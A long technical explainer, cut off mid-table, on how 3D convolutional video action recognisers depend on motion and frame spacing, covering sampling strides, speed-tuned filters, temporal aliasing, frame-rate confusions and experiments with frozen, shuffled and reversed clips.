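# How 3D convolutional video recognisers depend on motion and frame timing, and how frame-rate changes break them

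## How a 3D convolutional network reads a video

An action recognition program takes in the frames of a short video and names what happens in it, using one label from a fixed list, such as "mowing lawn" or "shaking hands". *Going Deeper into Action Recognition* (Herath, Harandi and Porikli, 2016) lists video surveillance, web-video search and sports analytics among the uses of action recognition. 3D convolutional networks are a family of neural networks for this task. Their basic operation is to slide a small learned filter over the video in three dimensions: height, width and time.

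A 3D convolutional filter combines neighbouring frames, so its output depends on how far apart in time the camera recorded them. If someone speeds the video up or removes every second frame, the output can change even though the remaining frames are unchanged. Evidence conflicts on how often this leads to a wrong label. Some experiments have found large accuracy losses when playback speed changes, while others have found recognisers that hardly use motion.

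### From file to clip

A ten-second video of someone mowing a lawn, recorded at 25 frames per second, has 250 frames. To save space, video formats store a few frames whole and, for the rest, mostly the differences from neighbouring frames, so a decoder first has to rebuild the full sequence of 250 colour images. The file also holds a timestamp for each frame, but standard recognisers receive only the images, in order.

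Most networks then take a clip with a fixed number of frames T, often 16 or 32. The sampling stride s is the step between those frames, so a stride of 1 takes consecutive frames and a stride of 2 takes every second frame. At f frames per second, the clip covers about T × s / f seconds. Sixteen frames of the lawn video cover 0.64 seconds at a stride of 1 and 3.2 seconds at a stride of 5. The stride also determines how far the mower travels between sampled frames.

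Two common ways to pick the frames are dense and uniform sampling, the terms used in *Deep Analysis of CNN-based Spatio-temporal Representations for Action Recognition* (Chen, Panda and colleagues, 2020). Dense sampling takes a run of neighbouring frames from one part of the video. Uniform sampling cuts the whole video into equal segments and takes one frame from each, so the stride increases with the length of the video. Eight frames lie about a quarter of a second apart in a two-second video and about 1.25 seconds apart in a ten-second video.

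Software then resizes and crops the frames and stacks them into one block of numbers. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, looped any video too short to fill a clip, which puts a jump from the last frame back to the first in the middle of the input.

### The 3D convolution

Write x_c(t, i, j) for the number in channel c at frame t, row i and column j. At the input the channels are the three colours. A 3D filter with temporal depth d and spatial size k has one weight for every channel, for each of d neighbouring frames and for each cell of a k × k patch. Its output is

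$$y(t,i,j) = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{\tau=0}^{d-1}\sum_{p=0}^{k-1}\sum_{q=0}^{k-1} w_c(\tau,p,q)\; x_c(t+\tau,\, i+p,\, j+q)$$

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The network computes this sum at every position and every frame, so the output is another block with a time axis of its own. A layer has many such filters, and each one produces one channel of the next layer's input.

If d = 1, the sum over τ has only one term, so the layer applies a 2D filter to each frame separately and no output depends on more than one frame. A 2D filter can also take several frames at once, treating them as extra colour channels. But Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) point out in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks* that the output is then a single image, so the time axis is gone after the first layer.

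Suppose a 3D filter is three frames deep and three pixels wide, with a weight of 1 on the left cell in the first frame, the centre cell in the second and the right cell in the third, and zeros elsewhere. If a bright spot of value 1 moves right across a black scene by one pixel per frame, all three weights can line up with it and the output reaches 3. If the spot moves left at the same speed or stays still, the output never exceeds 1. A 2D filter applied frame by frame gives the same peak response in all three cases.

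Tran, Bourdev and colleagues trained networks with filters of temporal depth 1, 3, 5 and 7 on UCF101, a set of short action videos. Depth 3 did best and depth 1 was clearly the worst. The networks' parameter counts differed by less than 0.3%, so size does not explain the gap.

Pooling layers between the convolutions shrink the block, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. They can also shrink the time axis, which can reduce accuracy. When Chen and colleagues removed temporal pooling from one 3D network, accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points on Kinetics, a large collection of YouTube clips, and by 6 points on Something-Something v2, whose classes depend much more on movement.

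Stacked layers also widen the stretch of video behind each number. In the network of Carreira and Zisserman, a value near the input draws on 7 frames, and a value near the output can in theory draw on 99. The last layers reduce everything to one score z per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{m} e^{z_m}}$$

### From clip scores to a video label

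A 0.64-second clip covers only a small part of a ten-second video, so the usual method is to run the network on several clips from the same video, average their probabilities and output the class with the highest average. Clip accuracy is the share of correct labels when the network uses a single clip, and video accuracy is the share after averaging.

A network's clip accuracy and video accuracy can differ widely. On Sports-1M, a collection of 1.1 million sports videos, Tran and colleagues measured 44.9% accuracy on single clips and 60.0% on whole videos when they averaged the same network's predictions over ten clips per video. Most of that gain comes from the first few clips. Feichtenhofer (2020), in *X3D*, found a large improvement from one clip to three and very little after that, which makes sense because three clips already cover the start, middle and end of a video.

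The effect of a timing fault on the video label depends on how many clips it reaches. A few missing frames in one place may spoil one clip out of ten and leave the label unchanged. A change of playback speed affects every clip, so there are no unaffected clips to offset the damaged ones.

### C3D, I3D, SlowFast and X3D

Tran, Bourdev and colleagues used the results of their depth experiment to build a network called C3D. It reads 16 consecutive frames, and all eight of its convolution layers use 3×3×3 filters. The first pooling layer keeps all 16 time steps, and each of the four later ones halves the number, to 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

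Carreira and Zisserman's I3D "inflates" a network already trained on still photographs. It turns each N × N filter into an N × N × N one by repeating the 2D weights N times along the time axis and dividing them by N. Given a video of one repeated photograph, the inflated network therefore produces the same output as the image network does for that photograph. A freshly inflated filter averages over its N frames regardless of their order, so any sensitivity to the direction of movement has to come from the later training on video. I3D trains on 64-frame clips at 25 frames per second. Carreira and Zisserman got their best results by adding a second copy of the network that takes optical flow, a separately computed map of how each pixel moves between frames.

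*SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that processes the same clip at two frame rates. In the paper's worked example, a Slow pathway takes 4 of 64 frames, at a stride of 16, and a Fast pathway takes 32, at a stride of 2. The Fast pathway has an eighth as many channels as the Slow one and accounts for about 20% of the computation. Side connections feed its results into the Slow pathway. The Slow pathway uses filters that span several frames only in its last two stages, since using them earlier lowered accuracy. Feichtenhofer and colleagues argue that this is because, at a stride of 16, a fast object moves so far between frames that a small patch in one frame has little relation to the same patch in the next.

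Feichtenhofer found X3D through a search that began with a tiny 2D network taking one frame per clip. He tried enlarging it along one axis at a time: frame rate, clip duration, picture resolution, depth and two kinds of width. He kept whichever change gave the best accuracy for the extra computation, then repeated the process. The first step increased one of the widths, and only in the second step did the network go from one frame to two.

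| Network | Frames in the clip | Sampling stride | Time covered at 25 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 16 | 1 | 0.64 s |
| I3D | 64 | 1 | 2.56 s |
| SlowFast, Slow pathway | 4 | 16 | 2.56 s |
| SlowFast, Fast pathway | 32 | 2 | 2.56 s |
| X3D-S | 13 | 6 | 3.12 s |
| X3D-M | 16 | 5 | 3.20 s |

The later designs reduce computation more than they improve accuracy. In tests by Chen and colleagues, I3D with a modern backbone and no temporal pooling reached 76.6% accuracy on Kinetics, compared with 76.4% for a SlowFast network they trained themselves. SlowFast was more sensitive to frame spacing. Retraining with uniform instead of dense sampling lowered I3D's accuracy by about half a percentage point and SlowFast's by about four and a half.

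### Two designs that process frames separately

To judge what the 3D filters contribute, one needs networks without them. The temporal segment network, or TSN, is the plainest. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Segment Networks*, cut the video into three segments, take a short snippet from each, run the same 2D network on every snippet and average the class scores. With single frames as snippets, the average is the same whatever order the frames come in. (The full system adds a second network for optical flow, which does carry motion.)

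Another option is a 2D network followed by an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory, with learned gates that control what it stores and discards. In *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (2014), Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues used a 2D network to turn each of 16 frames into a list of features and passed these to the LSTM in order. The LSTM produces a prediction at every frame, and the system averages the predictions. This design can use the order of the frames, but it combines information across them only after the 2D network has condensed each one, and Carreira and Zisserman suspect that fine, low-level motion is lost by then.

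3D filters do not guarantee better results. On Kinetics, Carreira and Zisserman measured accuracies of 63.3% for a 2D network with an LSTM, 56.1% for a variant of C3D and 71.1% for I3D on colour frames alone. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of 3D filters, because the C3D variant started from random weights while the other two networks had already been trained on photographs.

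### Four datasets

| Dataset | Classes | Videos | Example class |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 101 | over 12,000 | archery |
| HMDB51 | 51 | just under 7,000 | brushing hair |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | about 240,000 for training | mowing lawn |
| Something-Something v2 | 174 | about 220,000 | pushing something from left to right |

UCF101 and HMDB51 are older and smaller than Kinetics-400, which consists of YouTube clips about ten seconds long. In all three datasets, the object or background is often enough to identify the class. For example, a single frame showing a lawn and a mower is almost enough to identify the action.

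*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Something-Something dataset because of that weakness. Crowd workers received sentence templates with gaps, such as "Picking [something] up", and filmed themselves acting them out with objects of their own choice. The first version had 108,499 videos of two to six seconds, and version 2 roughly doubled that number. The same template appears with shoes, cups and pens, so the object is a weak clue to the class.

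A single frame is not enough to recognise the class "pushing something from left to right". A frame from the middle of such a video shows a hand against the left side of a cup. If the video is played backwards, the cup moves from right to left with the hand ahead of it, which is a different class in the same dataset, "pulling something from right to left". Both versions contain exactly the same frames, so neither a single frame nor an average over frames processed one by one can separate them. A network has to use the order of the frames to tell them apart.

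### What came after

The four 3D networks were published between 2015 (C3D) and 2020 (X3D). Transformers, which cut the input into pieces and learn which pieces to relate to which, have since taken over much of the field. Nguyen (2025), in *Video Understanding*, sorts models that link video and language into pre-Transformer designs, Transformer-based designs and designs built around a large language model. Many video transformers still use a single 3D convolution as their first layer, to cut the clip into small blocks a frame or two deep.

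Other systems have no filter that spans several frames. *SlowFast-LLaVA* (2024), a video model built around a language model, borrows the idea of a slow and a fast stream but extracts features from each frame independently, so any comparison between frames must happen later, in the language model. Nguyen argues that large vision-language models are often built on the assumption that skill with still images will carry over to understanding time. Their weaknesses in timing may therefore differ from those of a 3D network, and a result for C3D or I3D is weak evidence about these models.

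## How a change in frame rate alters what the network sees

When a cup slides across a table in a Something-Something video, a 3D filter works on how far the cup moves between one input frame and the next, not on its speed. That distance depends on the cup's speed, the camera and how the software picks frames.

### Shift and span

Suppose an object crosses the picture at V pixels per second. If the camera records f frames per second and the software reads them with a stride of s, then s/f seconds pass between one input frame and the next. In that time the object shifts by

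$$\Delta = \frac{V s}{f}$$

pixels. At 60 pixels per second, 30 frames per second and a stride of 1, the shift is 2 pixels. A stride of 2 doubles it.

V is measured in pixels after the video is resized. Tran and colleagues scaled videos to a height of 128 pixels for C3D, while Carreira and Zisserman scaled the shorter side to 256 pixels for I3D, so the same cup moves about half as many pixels per frame in C3D as in I3D.

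For a fixed number of frames T, a larger stride s increases both the shift and the clip's span, which is about T × s / f seconds. Changing only one of them requires a different number of frames. *3D CNNs with Adaptive Temporal Feature Resolutions* (2020) compares 32 frames at a stride of 2 with 64 frames at a stride of 1. Both inputs cover the same 64 recorded frames, but the second has half the shift and requires twice the computation in an ordinary network.

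### Filters tuned to one speed

The idea that a filter can pick out a speed is older than 3D convolutional networks. In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen (1985) stacked the frames of a moving bar into a block, with time as the third dimension, and looked at a slice through it. The bar appears in the slice as a slanted strip, and the slant gives the bar's speed. A filter whose weights lie along the same slant responds strongly to that bar, and much less to one moving faster, slower or in the opposite direction.

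Adelson and Bergen modelled human vision, where the time axis is real time. A 3D network's time axis is the frame number, so reading every second frame changes the strip's slant even though the bar's motion is the same.

A convolutional network can contain such filters. *Object segmentation from common fate* (2024) describes one whose weights were computed from a later model of this kind, and its outputs matched the original program's up to rounding. The evidence that ordinary training produces such filters is less direct. *STSBench* (2026) reports that 10 of the 32 filters in a one-layer 3D network came to resemble drifting striped patches, but that network was trained to predict recordings from motion-sensitive areas of the primate brain, not action labels. In the same work, the early layers of a 3D network trained on Kinetics predicted the responses of those neurons better than its late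 layers did. This suggests but does not prove that the early layers of an action recogniser contain similar filters.

Ras, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Factorization of 3D Convolutional Kernels*, built the tuning into their network, which learns one 2D template per filter and a rule for moving, turning or scaling it from each frame of the filter to the next. They tested it on handwritten digits that move in ways specific to each class. With ten training videos, it reached 47.7% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for ordinary 3D filters, whose weights are learned freely. With 5,000 videos, the ordinary filters did slightly better, at 99.4% compared with 98.8%. So a template that moves by a fixed amount per frame is a workable description of a 3D filter.

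### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the mechanism. A spot of light fades outwards from its centre as a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width σ = 1.5 pixels. The filter spans three frames and holds one copy of the spot in each, 2 pixels further along than in the last. It therefore matches a spot moving at 60 pixels per second, filmed at 30 frames per second and read at a stride of 1.

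If the spot lands e pixels away from its copy in the filter, their overlap falls by a factor of exp(−e²/4σ²). With the middle frame lined up, each outer frame is off by the difference between the actual shift Δ and the matched shift of 2. Dividing by the best possible response gives

$$R(\Delta) = \frac{1}{3}\left[1 + 2\exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta-2)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)\right]$$

| Input | Shift per frame, in pixels | Response |
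|---|---|---|
| Every frame, as in training | 2 | 1.00 |
| The spot moves at half speed | 1 | 0.93 |
| Every second frame | 4 | 0.76 |
| Every fourth frame | 8 | 0.35 |
| The spot stands still | 0 | 0.76 |
| The spot moves the other way | −2 | 0.45 |

Small errors reduce the response only slightly here, but large ones lower it towards one third, the value when only one of the three frames lines up. The filter's peak output is 0.76 both for a stationary spot and for the original spot read at a stride of 2, so the two cases cannot be told apart from that output alone.

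A real network has many filters, and some of them may match a shift of 4 pixels. When the stride doubles, activity can move from one group of filters to another. The predicted label stays the same if the later layers link both groups to the same action, which depends on the speeds in the training videos.

Filter size sets a stricter limit on the motion a network can follow. A filter three frames deep and three pixels wide, as in C3D, can follow a small spot through all three frames only if the spot moves no more than one pixel per frame. Pooling raises this limit in deeper layers. After the network has halved the picture's width and height three times, each cell is 8 original pixels wide, so the limit rises to about 8 pixels per frame. This is consistent with SlowFast's Slow pathway, which uses filters that span several frames only in its later layers.

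### Normalisation

The altered responses then pass through batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel using an average m and a variance v stored from training:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-m}{\sqrt{v+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a new frame spacing changes the typical size of x, the stored m and v no longer match the data, and every value in the channel comes out offset or stretched. This affects even channels unrelated to the moving object.

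In *Frame Flexible Network*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) propose this as a main reason accuracy falls when the number of frames differs from training, though they call the explanation a conjecture. They trained TSM, a 2D network that passes some features between neighbouring frames, once with 4 frames per video and once with 16, and found different stored statistics. Since the two networks also had different weights, the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from frame spacing. Accuracy also fell less at frame counts close to the one used in training, as one would expect from either gradual speed tuning or gradually drifting statistics.

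### Temporal aliasing

Some changes in frame spacing make one motion look exactly like another. A recogniser that reads a 24-frame-per-second video at a stride of 4 gets 6 frames per second. If the video shows a wheel with one painted spoke turning clockwise 4 times a second, the wheel makes two thirds of a turn between consecutive sampled frames. This puts the spoke exactly where one third of a turn anticlockwise would have put it, so the wheel appears to turn backwards twice a second.

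This is temporal aliasing. To avoid it, a repeating pattern must move less than half its repeat distance between frames, so the painted wheel needs more than 8 frames per second. A wheel with four identical spokes turning at the same speed repeats every quarter turn, so it needs more than 32. At 25 frames per second, the four-spoke wheel appears to turn backwards 2.25 times a second, even if the recogniser uses every frame.

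A longer gap between frames is not always more harmful than a shorter one. Suppose stripes repeat every 6 pixels and move right by 2 pixels per frame, and a filter has three striped patches that match this motion, giving a response of 1. At a stride of 2, the stripes move 4 pixels right between sampled frames, which looks identical to moving 2 pixels left, and the response drops to 0. At a stride of 3, they move 6 pixels and appear to stand still, so the response is also 0. At a stride of 4, they move 8 pixels, which looks the same as the original 2, and the response returns to 1.

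Later layers might learn to compensate for a change in a filter's response. Aliasing is worse, because if the frames are identical to those of a different motion, no later layer can tell the two motions apart from those frames. In practice, the rest of the picture often helps. For example, when a cart's wheels seem to turn backwards, its movement past the trees still shows that it is rolling forwards.

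Blurring a video over time before skipping frames reduces aliasing, and a camera does some of this when things move while its shutter is open. In *Learning Spatio-Temporal Downsampling for Effective Video Upscaling*, Xiang, Tian and colleagues (2022) analysed an object moving at constant speed and found severe aliasing when they kept one frame per interval, as a sampling stride does. A plain average over time, which is equivalent to ordinary motion blur, damaged spatial detail. Pooling layers can also cause aliasing inside a network. *Low Pass Filter for Anti-aliasing in Temporal Action Localization* (2021) reports aliasing errors in systems that find when an action starts and ends, when those systems downsample the time axis too coarsely.

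### Four changes that people confuse

"Changing the frame rate" can mean at least four things:

- **Playback speed** is how fast the video runs on screen. An editor can change it with or without removing frames.
- **Recording rate** is how many frames per second the camera takes. A higher rate gives new photographs of moments that the slower camera missed.
- **Sampling stride** belongs to the recogniser and leaves the file as it was.
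- **Frame dropping** removes frames that the camera did record. The later frames then close the gap, or copies fill it.

The effect of a frame-rate change depends on how the network's software selects frames. It can select them by frame count, taking every second frame in the file, for example, or by timestamp, taking the frame on screen at 0.0 seconds, 0.1 seconds and so on. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a function called *clips_at_regular_timestamps* that lets the user set the gap between frames in seconds.

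The table below uses a 30-frame-per-second video of an object that moves 2 pixels per frame. It lists how many pixels the object shifts between successive frames for two video readers. One reads every frame in the file, and the other reads whichever frame is on screen every thirtieth of a second.

| Change | Reading by frame count | Reading by timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
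| Double playback speed, all frames kept | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Double playback speed, every second frame removed | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Half playback speed, no frames added | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 0, 2 |
| Camera records 60 frames per second instead of 30 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| Stride of 2, or a doubled time gap | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| Every second frame missing, other timestamps unchanged | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4 |
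| Every second frame replaced by a copy of the one before | 0, 4, 0, 4 | 0, 4, 0, 4 |

When software reads by frame count, removing every second frame is the same as doubling the stride. Recording at 15 frames per second would also give the same shifts, although a slower camera may leave its shutter open longer and blur moving objects more. Rewriting the timestamps has no effect. When software reads by timestamp, the recording rate doesn't affect the input as long as it is high enough, but wrong timestamps do.

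Video editors offer several of these operations under one name. *How to speed up / slow down a video*, a guide to the free video converter FFmpeg, describes one method that copies every frame unchanged and writes new timestamps. Another uses a filter that halves each timestamp to double the speed, which drops frames unless the user also asks for a higher output frame rate. Someone who tests a recogniser on "double-speed" video can therefore find a large effect or none, depending on the command.

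### Limits of reading by timestamp

According to PyTorch's *How to sample video clips*, sampling frames by index and sampling them by time are equivalent when the frame rate is constant. The guide adds that many videos have a variable frame rate, and that sampling by index then takes too many frames from some parts of the video and too few from others. As a result, an object moving steadily seems to speed up and slow down.

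Choosing frames by timestamp can still leave uneven gaps, because a file has frames only at certain moments. In PyTorch's example, requesting one frame every half second from a 25-frame-per-second video returns frames at 2.00, 2.48, 3.00 and 3.48 seconds. The gaps alternate between 0.48 and 0.52 seconds, so motion at 60 pixels per second produces shifts that alternate between 28.8 and 31.2 pixels. This error is small for a half-second gap, but the rounding can be as large as a whole frame interval, which matters much more when the requested gap is only one or two frames long.

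When a clip extends past the end of the video, the library repeats the last frame by default, so a clip that starts too late turns into a still picture. It can instead go back to the clip's first valid frames. In the guide's example, two frames then alternate and everything in the picture jumps back and forth. Normally the library picks starting points early enough to avoid both problems.

Timestamps also cannot correct for a person who moves faster. A hurried wave of the hand has a larger V, and therefore a larger shift, even when the video's frame timing is perfect.

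### Repeated frames and slow motion

To slow an object down smoothly, a camera has to record more frames per second. If it films at 60 frames per second instead of 30 and playback stays at 30, an object that used to move 8 pixels per frame now moves 4. Showing each frame of the original video twice also halves the speed on screen, but the object alternates between standing still and jumping 8 pixels. In the Gaussian example, a filter matched to the even 4-pixel shift would respond to the repeated frames at about 0.73 of its maximum.

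The difference affects how one should read experiments on speed. Ganesh, Hofesmann and colleagues (2018), in *T-RECS*, resampled videos by a factor α with the rule that input frame i comes from original frame

$$l_i = \lfloor \alpha i \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With α = 2 the rule takes every second frame, and with α = 0.5 it uses each frame twice. Factors in between give uneven motion: α = 1.5 takes frames 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9, so an object that moved 2 pixels per frame now alternates between 4 and 2.

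For a separate set of test videos, Ganesh and colleagues filled in missing frames by linear interpolation, which blends the two nearest frames. If a soft spot moves only slightly between those frames, the blend looks like one slightly wider spot in between, but if it moves far, the blend shows two faint spots with nothing between them. FFmpeg can also estimate how objects moved and generate new frames from that estimate. This can make the motion even, but the pixels in the new frames are only estimates.

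### Why a longer span can help while a larger shift hurts

A stride of 1 keeps the shift between frames small, but four consecutive frames cover only about an eighth of a second, and few actions are recognisable in so short a time. A larger stride captures more of the action but increases the shift between frames.

Tran, Ray and colleagues (2017), in *ConvNet Architecture Search for Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, measured the balance on UCF101. They trained the same small 3D network on four-frame clips at six different strides:

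| Stride | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip accuracy | 43.8% | 46.3% | 46.1% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 36.9% |

Tran and colleagues suggest that clips at a stride of 1 lack context, and that beyond a stride of 4 the frames have too little in common for 3D filters to learn from. A 2D network with the same number of layers reached 42.2% from a single frame, which was better than the 3D network did from four frames at strides of 8 and above. The 3D network had about three times as many parameters and may have overfit the small dataset, but it had the same number of parameters at a stride of 2.

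These networks were trained and tested at the same stride, so their filters could adapt to the larger shift. In a frame-rate mismatch, such as when a network trained at a stride of 2 is used at a stride of 4, the network gets a span that worked well in the table, but its filters and stored averages still fit the smaller shift.

Retraining the weights may not be enough either, since the right architecture also depends on the frame rate. Carreira and Zisserman argue that the span of time each value covers should grow from layer to layer at a pace that suits the frame rate. If it grows too fast, the network may mix up edges from different objects, and if it grows too slowly, the network may miss how the scene develops. For video at 25 frames per second, they got better results by not pooling over time in the first two pooling layers.

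## How much recognition depends on motion and frame order

A change in frame spacing matters less if the network can recognise the action without using motion. Researchers have tested how often this is possible by freezing videos, shuffling their frames and playing them backwards. Some have also removed everything except the motion.

### One frame repeated sixteen times

The simplest way to take the motion out of a clip is to fill it with copies of one frame. In *What Makes a Video a Video*, Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018) trained C3D on normal video and tested it on clips altered this way. Clip accuracy fell from 79% to 54% on UCF101 and from 47% to 31% on Kinetics.

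Huang and colleagues argue that the 25-point loss on UCF101 should not be attributed entirely to missing motion, because repeating a frame also has two other effects. It gives the network a kind of input that was absent from its training, since even a video of someone sitting still contains small movements. It may also discard the frame that shows the action best. For example, one ice-skating clip in their data has a stretch in the middle with nobody in the picture. They built a separate tool to correct for each problem.

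The temporal generator is a second neural network. It takes a single frame x and produces a 16-frame clip G(x) with invented movement. During training, Huang and colleagues ran both the invented clip and the real clip X through C3D and compared the activity at several layers. Writing φ_l for the output of layer l, the generator learns to minimise

$$L = \sum_{l} d\big(\phi_l(G(x)),\ \phi_l(X)\big)$$

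where d is a normalised distance between two blocks of numbers. The invented clip doesn't have to look realistic. It only has to produce the activity inside C3D that a real clip would. A generator that learned to match pixels instead recovered less of the lost accuracy. The training used no class labels, and at test time the generator receives only the one frame, so it has no way of knowing how the person in that video actually moved.

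The frame selector runs the generator and C3D on each candidate frame separately and keeps the frame for which C3D's top class probability is highest. The order of the frames therefore cannot influence the choice.

| Input to C3D | Loss on UCF101, in percentage points | Loss on Kinetics, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One frame, repeated | 25 | 15 |
| One frame with generated movement | 9 | about 9 |
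| Selected frame with generated movement | 6 | 5 |

(The accuracies above are rounded, which is why 47 minus 31 gives 16 rather than 15.)

With both tools, C3D came within one percentage point of its normal accuracy on about 40% of the classes in UCF101 and 35% of those in Kinetics. "Walking with dog" and "playing paintball" depended least on the real motion, while push-ups and juggling depended on it most, although the tools still raised accuracy by 25 points for push-ups and 17 for juggling. When Huang and colleagues used four real frames instead of one and filled in the rest with the generator, C3D did about as well as with all sixteen.

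Huang and colleagues describe the remaining 6 and 5 points as upper bounds on the effect of motion. The frame selector makes that doubtful, because picking the most confident of several frames can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to motion, which would hide part of the loss. Such gains can be large. When they picked the frame using the correct label, accuracy on Kinetics was 11 points higher than for normal video. Without the selector, the loss is about 9 points on both datasets, so 5 to 9 points is a safer estimate of what C3D gained from the real motion in these videos.

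### Informative and expected motion

On UCF101, adding invented movement to the clip recovered 16 of the 25 lost accuracy points. C3D needed some movement in its input, but for most videos it did not need the original movement.

Motion can therefore matter to a recogniser in two ways. Informative motion helps to tell one class from another, as the path of the balls does in juggling. Expected motion is the kind of frame-to-frame change seen in training, and the network needs it to work normally even when that motion does not identify the class. In a video of someone walking a dog, the dog identifies the class, but the network still needs the moving legs and background because every training video of that class had them.

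The filters described earlier suggest why freezing such a video harms recognition. In the Gaussian example, the filter's response to a stationary spot was 0.76 of its maximum. A drop of that size would hardly matter in one filter, but if it happens in hundreds at once, the later layers receive a pattern of activity they never received in training, and the score for "walking with dog" can fall even though the dog is clearly visible.

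A change in frame rate can disturb the expected motion in any class, including classes a person could name from a photograph. A recogniser may therefore get little information from motion and still make mistakes when the motion changes. Huang and colleagues' experiment makes this plausible, but it does not show how large the effect of a speed change would be, because they tested frozen clips rather than altered speeds.

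The two roles of motion are hard to separate completely. The generator learned from many real videos, and for a frame of a juggler it produced movement around the critical areas of the picture. That movement contains no information about the particular video, but it might resemble juggling closely enough to push C3D towards the right label. Some of the 16 recovered points may have come from this resemblance rather than from making the clip look normal. For yawning, by contrast, the generated movement was not specific to the action.

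### Still clips in newer networks

In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Hwang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the still-clip test on four later 3D networks. They drew ten videos at random from each of the 400 Kinetics classes and kept the 1,900 that all four networks classified correctly, so accuracy on the normal videos was 100%. They then filled each clip with copies of one frame, trying every frame in turn.

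| Network | Still clips classified correctly |
|---|---|
| SlowFast | 69.4% |
| I3D | 69.1% |
| X3D | 67.4% |
| ir-CSN, a 3D network with cheaper filters | 62.3% |

These figures are close to the earlier ones for C3D, which kept 68% of its normal accuracy on UCF101 and 66% on Kinetics. So networks of quite different design lose roughly a third of their normal accuracy when the video contains no motion. Hwang and colleagues used no generator, so their results can't separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar input.

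The choice of videos also affects the result. A video that all four networks get right probably has clearer appearance cues (information visible in a single frame) than one of the 2,100 that Hwang and colleagues left out, so networks may recognise a smaller share of still clips across Kinetics as a whole. The selection also creates a bias in the other direction, because some of the 1,900 were presumably borderline cases that the networks happened to get right, and almost any disturbance would turn a few of those into errors.

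Training a network on still frames from the start avoids the unfamiliar input. In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022) trained a 2D network this way on UCF101, and it reached 65.6% accuracy from single frames. Guessing among the 101 classes would give about 1%.

### Shuffling the frames

Shuffling a clip keeps every frame and changes only the order, whereas a still clip loses whatever the other frames showed. Hwang and colleagues divided each clip into chunks of N successive frames and shuffled the frames within each chunk. With N = 4, a frame can move at most three places. When N equals the clip length (16 frames for X3D and 32 for the other networks), a frame can move anywhere in the clip.

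Accuracy fell gradually as the chunks grew, but even after a complete shuffle, each network did better than on still clips. A complete shuffle severely disturbs frame spacing as well as order. In a fully shuffled 32-frame clip, successive frames were on average 11 frames apart in the original. The networks therefore kept most of their labels for these 1,900 videos despite very irregular timing.

Hwang and colleagues also shuffled rows of pixels within each frame, which harmed recognition much more than shuffling frames did. This shows that the networks rely heavily on the layout of the picture, but it does not measure how heavily, because shuffling four rows of pixels and shuffling four frames do not damage the video equally.

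Three of their videos show how the effect of shuffling depends on appearance. In a video of the class "riding or walking with a horse", the horse and the farm behind it were both clues to the right label, and all four networks labelled the video correctly under every shuffle. In another, a tattoo machine was a moderately good clue to "getting a tattoo". In a video of someone eating chips, neither the hand nor the wooden wall behind it was specific to the action, and shuffling often led to a wrong label.

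Hwang and colleagues then tested this explanation on artificial videos, eight frames long, in which a simple shape moves across a patterned background at 3 to 5 pixels per frame. The videos used eight backgrounds, eight shapes and eight directions of movement. In one dataset, each class had its own background, shape and direction. In another, the background was random and each class had its own shape and direction. In the last, only the direction identified the class. They trained a 3D network on each dataset and then shuffled the frames of the test videos. The network that could use all three cues lost little accuracy, and the network that could use only direction lost the most.

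That last network still reached 28.7% after a complete shuffle, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it benefited from runs of frames that happened to stay in order. For example, if a filter receives frames 1, 4 and 7 of a horse walking to the right, the horse still moves right, but in jumps.

The score of 28.7% on the artificial videos does not need this explanation, because a network could score that high without using frame order. A shape moving left can pass through the same positions as one moving right, and after a complete shuffle the two produce the same range of clips, so no network could reliably tell them apart. But the positions still lie along a line, which narrows the eight possible directions to two. A network that used only the line could therefore reach 50%.

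The evidence from Kinetics is better. For each random order, Hwang and colleagues counted how often the filters in the first layer received frames in the right sequence. Take the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 and a filter three frames deep. Including the shorter groups at the two ends, the filter processes the groups (2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 1), (4, 1, 5) and (1, 5). Three of the five are in sequence, a ratio of 60%. When they shuffled across the whole clip, accuracy rose with this ratio. That fits their explanation, but orders with long unbroken runs also tend to have smaller jumps between neighbouring frames, and the smaller jumps may be what helps. (Hwang and colleagues went on to use shuffling as a defence against pixel attacks, small computed changes to pixel values that make a classifier err.)

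### Playing videos backwards

Reversing a clip is a much gentler change. Every shift Δ between frames becomes −Δ, but the size of the shifts and the smoothness of the movement stay the same. Reversal therefore tests whether the network uses the direction of time.

In *Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2018) trained I3D on normal videos and tested it on normal and reversed ones. For comparison, they built I2D, a version of I3D with 2D filters in place of all the 3D ones.

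| Test videos | I3D | I2D |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetics, normal | 71.1% | 67.0% |
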